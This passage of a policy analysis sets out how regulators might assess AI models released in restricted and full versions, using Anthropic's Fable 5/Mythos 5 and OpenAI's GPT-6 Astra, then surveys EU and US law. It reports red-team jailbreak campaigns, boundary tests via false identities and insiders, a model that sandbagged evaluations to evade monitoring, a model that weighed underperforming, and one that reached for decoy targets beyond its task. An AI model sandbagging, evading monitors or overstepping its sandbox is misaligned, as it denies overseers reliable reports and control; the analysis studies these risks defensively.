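Critics of strict rules can also point out that today's general biological models are not very good at the tasks that cause the most concern. The altered Evo 2 scored 0.59, far below what a specialised tool achieved without it. A recent NTI survey of the field found that general models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, and that purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks. The experts it consulted described recent progress as refinement rather than fundamental change.

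This is a good reason not to treat every large biological model as a weapon, but it is less reassuring about biological models as a whole, because the better specialised tools can also be misused. NTI's framework accounts for this by placing its example of a general, untested model at level 2 and reserving level 4 for a model built around high-risk pathogens.

#### Science that others can check

Withholding weights makes it harder for scientists to reproduce one another's work. Carter and Butchello accept peer review and reproduction as reasons for access, but they also suggest that publishing the code alone may be enough for others to judge a new method. That would let a laboratory claim credit without releasing the trained model.

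Research on safeguards faces the same difficulty. Black and colleagues left some details out of their paper and share their code only on reasonable request. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the code for fine-tuning them. Both groups had good reasons, but withholding this material makes it harder for other scientists to check how much ability the altered models regained.

Some defensive research also needs more access than an ordinary API gives. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, trained small detectors on the numbers Evo 2 produces internally as it processes DNA. These detectors could find signs of antibiotic resistance in metagenomic data, which is DNA from samples that contain many organisms. Because Evo 2's weights are published, the work required no arrangement with its developers.

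The Arc Institute hopes that its designed virus will lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The virus and the work on antibiotic resistance are benefits of an open model, but that model was trained without data on human viruses. These results therefore support publishing filtered models. They don't show that scientists would lose much if developers withheld unfiltered ones from the public.

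#### Vaccines

Vaccine researchers have the most to lose from filtering, because it weakens a model on the viruses they study. Black and colleagues warn that this could slow vaccine design during an epidemic. An honest laboratory without machine-learning skills may have to use the weakened model, while someone who wants to misuse it can restore the missing ability for a modest sum.

Gated access would serve vaccine researchers better than a filtered model alone. A developer could publish the filtered model for general use and give vetted vaccine laboratories the complete one. EvolutionaryScale's separate open and hosted models show that a company can maintain two versions, although most academic groups would struggle to pay for this. Laboratories wrongly denied access would still have only the weaker model.

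Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists everywhere could share results immediately. This would help when a vaccine is most urgently needed. But the data would remain public after the outbreak ended, and anyone could use them to train or alter a model.

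## How to assess a restricted configuration separately from the full system

A developer that gives the public a limited version of a model and vetted users the full one has to justify two releases of the same weights. A regulator can reach a different verdict on each, because they give users different abilities. But the verdict on the public version is valid only while its users can't reach the full model. An assessor therefore also has to test the filters, account checks and weight security that separate the two versions.

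### Why the verdict depends on the boundary

Let *R* be the risk from the restricted version while the boundary holds, *F* the risk if the full system became public, and *q* the chance that this happens during the period of approval:

*expected risk = (1 − q) × R + q × F*

In the earlier invented example, the API added 0.0002 successful attacks and the open release added 0.036. If a regulator tolerates up to 0.0005 added attacks, it can approve the API only if the chance that someone steals and publishes the weights is below about 0.8%. The regulator needs an estimate for the full system to work out that limit, even if nobody has asked to release the full system.

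When a developer publishes the weights, any user can remove the boundary, so *q* is close to 1 and the expected risk is close to *F*. The assessor therefore has to judge the full system, including altered copies. Toh and Jain point out that nobody has to evaluate these copies before use. For a locked device, *q* depends on how long the lock is likely to last.

An assessment can proceed in six steps:

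| Step | Evidence needed | What a false pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the configuration | Model version, tools, safeguards, user group, location of the weights, fine-tuning rights | The approval names a product, and the developer later changes what the name covers |
| 2. Measure the full system | Tests by skilled people with the safeguards off and good tools available | The model scores low because it refused, held back or lacked a tool |
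| 3. Measure the restricted version | Tests through an ordinary account with every safeguard running | Testers ask plainly and never try to get around the filters |
| 4. Test the boundary | Attempts to jailbreak the model, upgrade an account, leak access, steal the weights or abuse an insider's position | Testers attack the filters but ignore the accounts and servers |
| 5. Decide | A written argument that links the results to a limit on risk | The approval rests on conditions that nobody can check |
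| 6. List what voids the approval | Named changes, and a duty to report them | The approval has no end date or survives publication of the weights |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) contains evidence for most of these steps.

### Step 1: define the configuration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software.

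The main difference is a set of classifiers that run only on Fable 5. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model or build competing frontier models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Through the API, a flagged request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback model.

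An assessor of Fable 5 also has to examine Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sends flagged requests to its most recent Opus model. Fable 5 could therefore become more helpful in biology whenever a new Opus model is released, even if Fable 5's own weights and classifiers stay the same.

Product names can also hide differences in what users may do. In Anthropic's launch announcement, one group of partners has the cyber safeguards lifted, while a planned group of biologists would have the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but keep the cyber ones. The announcement calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so an approval for "Mythos 5" would not make clear which dangerous capabilities it covered.

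Where the weights are stored matters even for a hosted model. Customers can also use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so an assessor has to ask who holds copies of the weights and whose staff can access them.

The definition has to include tools because they can change what a model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews evidence that software that lets a model plan and call other programs can make it more capable than the bare model. Such software can even restore help that the bare model would refuse to give. One of the paper's examples is CRISPR-GPT, a system of this kind that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Testing a chatbot would therefore provide little evidence of what the same weights can do when connected to laboratory software.

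### Step 2: measure the full system with safeguards off

Anthropic ran its biological red-teaming, its uplift trials and its tests on known weapons with an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. It ran its automated tests on novel biology with the final Mythos 5. It then compared the results with two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

- CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
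- CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of that kind.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

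Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it does came from a planning exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert on language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours.

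This suggests the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for specialists. The teams also produced only written plans, and Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs from its tests would work in a laboratory.

Other results supported Anthropic's judgement. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after finding flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

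Anthropic still added broad biology classifiers to Fable 5 because it thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. This was sensible, given how close the threshold judgment was. An assessor who took "threshold not crossed" to mean "safe to release without safeguards" would have wrongly cleared the model.

The cyber results were clearer. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, on a test based on the Firefox browser that left out some of its normal defences. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model took over a simulated small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending it. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human help to complete large operations.

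Tests with the filters off may still understate a model's capabilities. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but it did not directly compare the helpful-only version's performance with the final model's.

### Step 3: measure the restricted version as users meet it

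In ExploitBench, models try to develop attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, and did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary use of Fable 5. But the classifiers flagged each attempt after an average of 27 turns, so an assessor would want to know what the model had produced by then. Anthropic also says that the cyber evaluations in its launch announcement did not involve attempts to evade the safeguards, so the results provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could get.

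The fallback model needs its own biological assessment. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the virology questions with images, lower than Mythos 5 but more than twice the experts' average. Fable 5's users lose access to the newest biological abilities but can still reach a model with considerable virological knowledge. Preventing misuse then depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards, including the narrower weapons filters that Anthropic has used on all its recent frontier models.

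This step should also measure how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent. Anthropic reported that the fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At launch, however, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, which meant that many biologists using the public version were in practice using the older model.

### Step 4: test the boundary

#### Jailbreaks

Several groups attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards before or around its launch:

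| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, and some multi-step attacks; no reliable way to complete long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
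| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more looking for a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |

These are serious tests, but several did not use Fable 5 itself. Participants in the public bounty and Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards. Participants in the bounties also had no API access, which prevented heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The UK institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength relative to others.

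All the tests in the table are about cyber, so they don't show how well Fable 5's new biology classifiers resist attack, which an assessor concerned about weapons would most need to know.

#### Account upgrades, leaks and insiders

A user may also cross the boundary through the developer's own sign-up process. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a programme in which individuals verify their identity online, and higher levels of verification unlock more powerful features. Those approved for the top tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. An assessor could test this boundary by applying with false or borrowed identities, recording how many are accepted, and checking whether access ends promptly when the developer revokes it.

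In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had never checked users' nationality and had no reliable way to verify it in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Insiders have already passed these checks, so the assessor needs a different test for them. The assessor could ask staff at a vetted laboratory to make requests outside the approved project, then check whether the developer notices. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests, but someone who spreads a project over several months could still leave an incomplete record.

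#### Theft

Anthropic says in the system card that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting past the boundary to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such attackers are currently prioritising this.

For those attackers, an assessor should assume that *q* is substantial and give the full system's risk more weight. The same boundary may be good enough against someone misusing an ordinary account alone. Because the boundary's adequacy depends on the attacker, the assessment should state which attackers it covers rather than give a single verdict of "secure".

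### Step 5: approve, refuse or attach conditions

A regulator could use the same evidence to approve Fable 5 for the public, approve Mythos 5 for named organisations, and refuse to let the developer publish the weights. It could also attach conditions, such as requiring the developer to keep logs, report new jailbreaks within a set time or repeat the boundary tests every few months. If a developer has not shown that its safeguards hold, Toh and Jain would give the model the narrowest access its tier allows, or provisionally move it into a stricter tier.

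The approval should state how serious a bypass must be for the regulator to withdraw it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened without such a rule. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the government issued its order on 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

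Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company argued that the bypass had reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. This is a good argument about what the researchers obtained, but it doesn't rule out someone using the method to get more.

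Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the user gets beyond what other tools already allow;
- how many different harmful tasks the method unlocks;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people can find the method.

The scores could help a regulator decide whether an approval still stands. A bypass that gives no more help than Opus 4.8 already provides leaves the verdict on Fable 5 mostly intact, while one that gives Mythos-level help on many tasks undermines it. Regulators would still have to choose which scores trigger action, and the companies behind the proposal would lose sales if a model were suspended.

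### Step 6: name the changes that void the approval

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, so its configuration was no longer the one testers had examined in early June. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Even a stricter safeguard can therefore make earlier measurements out of date.

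Small changes can be frequent. Two days after the date of its system card, Anthropic revised the card because it had changed how Fable 5 handles requests about building frontier models. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical, so an approval could specify which steps to repeat:

- After a change to the filters or the fallback model, the assessor repeats steps 3 and 4.
- After a change to the user group or the checks on it, the assessor repeats step 4.
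- After new training, new tools or new fine-tuning rights, the assessor repeats steps 2 to 4.
- If the weights leave the developer's control, through publication or theft, the approval ends.

Moving the model from hosting to a locked device should also void the approval, because some of the safeguards the assessor tested don't work offline.

On 1 September, less than three months after the first pair, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again described one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic says the new model is more capable, so the earlier full-system results give only a lower bound on its capabilities.

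### GPT-6 Astra's split release

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way but kept one product name. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model meets its "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The reported results came from a version with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. OpenAI says these results do not describe the default version.

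Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the launch that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. According to Fortune (2026), this group includes the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well it chose them.

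A threshold result describes the full system, but a release decision also depends on the safeguards and the users. OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold and released a restricted version. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but still withheld the model's biological abilities from the public.

To assess the public version of Astra, a regulator would need to know how well all its safeguards work together. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure doesn't include the effect of OpenAI's classifiers and later reviews, so the share of attacks that get past all the safeguards could be much lower than 8.5%.

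OpenAI also tested whether a model might cross a boundary without a malicious user. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and set up decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did. An assessor should include such tests for any model that can run programs, because vetting users does not prevent this kind of failure.

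The user group also grew in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected Daybreak organisations were to get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and API developers. An assessment based only on the Daybreak organisations would not have covered these later users.

### Setting out the argument as a safety case

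A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and railways write safety cases for their regulators. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

Anthropic's system card is not laid out this way, but an assessor could write a case for Fable 5 from it. The main claim would be that offering Fable 5 to the public through Anthropic's servers adds no more than a tolerable amount of cyber risk. Five smaller claims would support it:

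1. The assessor knows roughly what the model can do without safeguards. The evidence is the Firefox test, ExploitBench and the UK institute's simulated networks.
2. An ordinary user gets no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 gives. The evidence is that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.
3. Opus 4.8 is itself acceptable for public use. This depends on a separate assessment of that model.
4. An attacker needs long enough to break the safeguards that Anthropic can notice and respond. The evidence is the jailbreak tests, the stored traffic and the company's plans for urgent repairs.
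5. Stolen accounts, insiders and theft of the weights add little risk. The evidence would have to include security tests and records of past failures.

The main claim fails if any of these claims is badly wrong, so strong evidence for one can't make up for missing evidence for another. Claims 4 and 5 are the weakest. The jailbreak tests measure how long an attack takes but not how soon Anthropic would notice it, and the company's warning about state attackers limits what claim 5 can cover.

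A similar case for biology would be harder to make because the full system is close to a threshold, the jailbreak results concern another field, and Anthropic admits that a capable state might get access to the unprotected model. The company could still argue that the overall risk is low because few such attackers are trying, but that argument depends on the attackers' intentions, which can change without warning.

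### Objections

#### Developers supply most of the evidence

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself and decided when the evidence was good enough to launch. OpenAI did the same with Astra. Both companies earn money from a release and can choose which results to emphasise.

Outside testers reduce this problem. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give US government partners early access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they could test each independently before a broad release. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. But outside testers also need enough time. The UK institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model. A regulator that wanted finished results before launch would need either the legal power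 to delay it or the developer's agreement.

#### Tests may miss abilities

A low score can mean testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Anthropic says getting the best scientific work from its models still takes expertise in both science and language models, so a skilled user might get more from the model than the testers did.

The model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers gave Astra adversarial instructions to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says that Astra generally respects restrictions better than its predecessor, but the result still means that monitoring a model's written reasoning is not enough to rule out a deliberately low score.

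Because tests can miss abilities, an assessor can treat a model as having crossed a threshold without being certain that it has, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and CB-1 capabilities. This makes the assessor less likely to pass a dangerous model, but it also restricts some models that would have been safe.

#### Testers have days and attackers have years

Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but attackers will have much longer. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, a standard statistical rule gives a 95% upper limit on the discovery rate of about three per 1,000 hours. Ten people attacking full-time for a year would spend about 20,000 hours, and at that upper limit they would find about 60. This assumes that they are as skilled as the testers and that the safeguards stay the same.

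A developer can keep repairing a hosted model, so the model's exposure to misuse depends on how quickly the developer fixes each jailbreak compared with how long attackers need to find the next one. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs 3 days to notice and fix it. The model is open to misuse about 9% of the time. If the attackers keep the jailbreak secret and the developer takes 30 days, the figure rises to 50%. An assessor should therefore test how fast the developer detects and fixes a new jailbreak, as well as how long the safeguards withstand attack.

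## What current law attaches to each configuration

A regulator can complete all six assessment steps and still lack the legal power to act on the result. As of December 2026, the European Commission can make a developer restrict a general-purpose model already on the market. In June the US Commerce Department used export law to allow one version of a model again while another stayed blocked, though lawyers doubt it had the authority. California requires developers to publish and report but can't stop a release. China mainly regulates services offered to its own public, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing.

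### European Union: duties on the model

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate rules for models and for the systems built with them. The rules for a system depend mainly on its purpose, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it calls an API or runs on a laptop. The duties for a general-purpose model fall on the company that provides it.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) describes two tiers of duties under the EU AI Act. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep documentation and share information with regulators. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run safety evaluations, reduce the risks they find and report on security. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

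Both tiers of duties apply once a provider places the model on the EU market. Recital 97 lists APIs, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to do this. A closed API, published weights and a locked copy inside a device can therefore all trigger the same duties.

#### Limits of the open-source exemption

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very capable model doesn't free its provider from the stricter rules for such models.

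Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not count as open source. ESM3-open, published for academic research, would probably not qualify.

Recital 112 of the EU AI Act says that early notice to the Commission is especially valuable for models that a provider plans to publish, because the rules may be harder to enforce after publication.

#### Release methods and versions in the Code of Practice

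The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists a model's release and distribution strategy as a possible source of systemic risk. Its suggested safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and keeping the weights private at first.

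Signatories must send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, describing every version on offer and how the versions differ in safeguards and risk. The Commission's guidelines generally treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so Anthropic would cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single report and justify both versions there.

A signatory can do a lighter assessment of a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, but only if it knows of no difference between the two models, including in safeguards, that would be likely to raise the risk. An open-weight version whose users can remove the safeguards would rarely qualify.

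The Code's security rules depend more directly on the configuration. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption saves effort where theft would add little risk, but it has the baseline problem described earlier, because each more capable open release lowers the protection that the Code requires for other models.

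#### What the Commission can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

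The power to restrict would let the Commission allow API access to a model while blocking downloads of its weights. But the Act has no general requirement that the Commission approve a model before release, so a company can publish the weights first and face questions only when a recall would achieve little.

People who alter published weights have few legal duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing knowledge of viruses with at most 0.4% of the computing power used to train it. The one-third threshold is indicative, but a regulator who relied on it would miss nearly every alteration that matters for misuse.

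#### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to such internal use. The question matters in practice because OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

One argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use is that a company puts a system "into service" when it uses the system itself. Another is that the output may be used in the EU even if the model isn't on sale there. However, Article 2 exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

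An AI company that uses a new model to write code for its next product would struggle to rely on that recital, because the code helps make something for customers. A company that only runs experiments has a better case. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company may have no clear legal duties for a model it keeps internal because the model is too dangerous to release.

#### Whether biological models count

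The Act clearly includes biological weapons among the risks it is meant to reduce. But only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk, and it is much less clear whether a biological AI model can be general-purpose.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model to ESM3. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 supports coverage because it treats models with at least a billion weights, trained on large amounts of data, as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. Recital 99 weighs against coverage because its examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

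The Commission's guidelines make the Act less likely to cover models such as ESM3. Paragraph 17 sets two indicative criteria: the model's training took more than 10²³ calculations, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Paragraph 19 explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way.

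Hopkins thinks the Commission could fix this without changing the Act. It could state that sequences of amino acids or DNA count as language, since paragraph 17 doesn't specify human language. Or it could use paragraph 20, which allows for models that miss the usual criteria but are exceptionally general. The second route looks sounder, because counting proteins as language fits badly with paragraph 19, which is about abilities that come from human language. Under paragraph 20, the Commission would only have to accept that a model can be general within biology.

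Neither route would clearly cover the downloadable version, which is the smallest ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues give about 10²⁴ training calculations for that model, but Hopkins gives that figure for the largest, which fits the models' sizes better. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight per training token. For 1.4 billion weights and 771 billion tokens, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹, roughly a fifteenth of the paragraph 17 threshold. Duties might therefore apply to the hosted version but not to the downloadable one.

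The Commission could still designate a smaller model under Article 51, but only if the model already counts as general-purpose. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Commentators also disagree about whether coverage would be worthwhile. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. In response to the worry that coverage would burden science, Hopkins points to the research exemption and the lighter duties for less powerful models. The exemption covers only models built solely for research, so it would not help a company that sells access.

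### United States: June 2026

Until June 2026, the US government had no regular way to control who could use a hosted model. Within four weeks, it set up a voluntary scheme, blocked two versions of one model, restored access to the more capable version for selected users, and then lifted the restrictions on both.

#### 2 June: a voluntary scheme

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

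The order places the 30 days before the gated release, whereas AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes them as a review before public release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The test covers only cyber capability, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities but no hacking ability would fall outside the scheme.

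#### 12 June: a licence for foreign users

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company in a letter not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get the models.

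The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not forbid Americans to use either version. Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't check nationality. A developer that already checked nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving its other customers.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

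#### 26 June: the more capable version returns first

Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

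The version with fewer safeguards came back before the one built for the public. This order makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the model, because it knew who was on the list but not who Fable 5's customers were. It makes less sense as a response to the reported jailbreak, which let Fable 5 users do nothing they couldn't already do with weaker models.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing who got access company by company, without any law or process.

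#### 30 June: the restrictions end

A third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both versions. Anthropic had by then promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing, but no general rule came with these commitments.

#### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

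The June letters are the clearest example of a government approving one configuration and blocking another, but their legal basis is weaker than that suggests. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

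Both grounds require the export rules to cover the model. Those rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one. Commerce also had to treat sending requests to a server as an export, although the weights never left the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

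Mayer Brown also calls it unprecedented to use a country-specific rule to restrict foreigners of every nationality, but it finds that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the Commerce order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The executive order bars reading its text as a licensing power, but that did not settle the matter because Commerce relied on a different law.

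The Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. The Commerce Department could therefore claim authority over a model on Anthropic's servers, but it would have little over weights that a US company had already published and, in practice, none over copies abroad. No one has tested whether the department could stop a company from publishing weights in the first place.

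#### What followed

The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered. A developer outside the talks would have trouble learning whether a planned release was supposed to go through the framework.

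In September, six companies signed the White House accord on "super intelligence". They promised internal controls covering biological, chemical and cyber threats, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could examine each configuration separately, but the accord doesn't give auditors the power to block a release.

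A binding rule on computing power followed on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give Chinese companies, among others, remote access to large amounts of computing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that this includes computing used to train or supply models for such companies. The threshold depends on the chips, so the rule applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

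The same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had extended export controls to the weights of advanced closed models, though the Trump administration never enforced it.

### California and New York: duties on the developer

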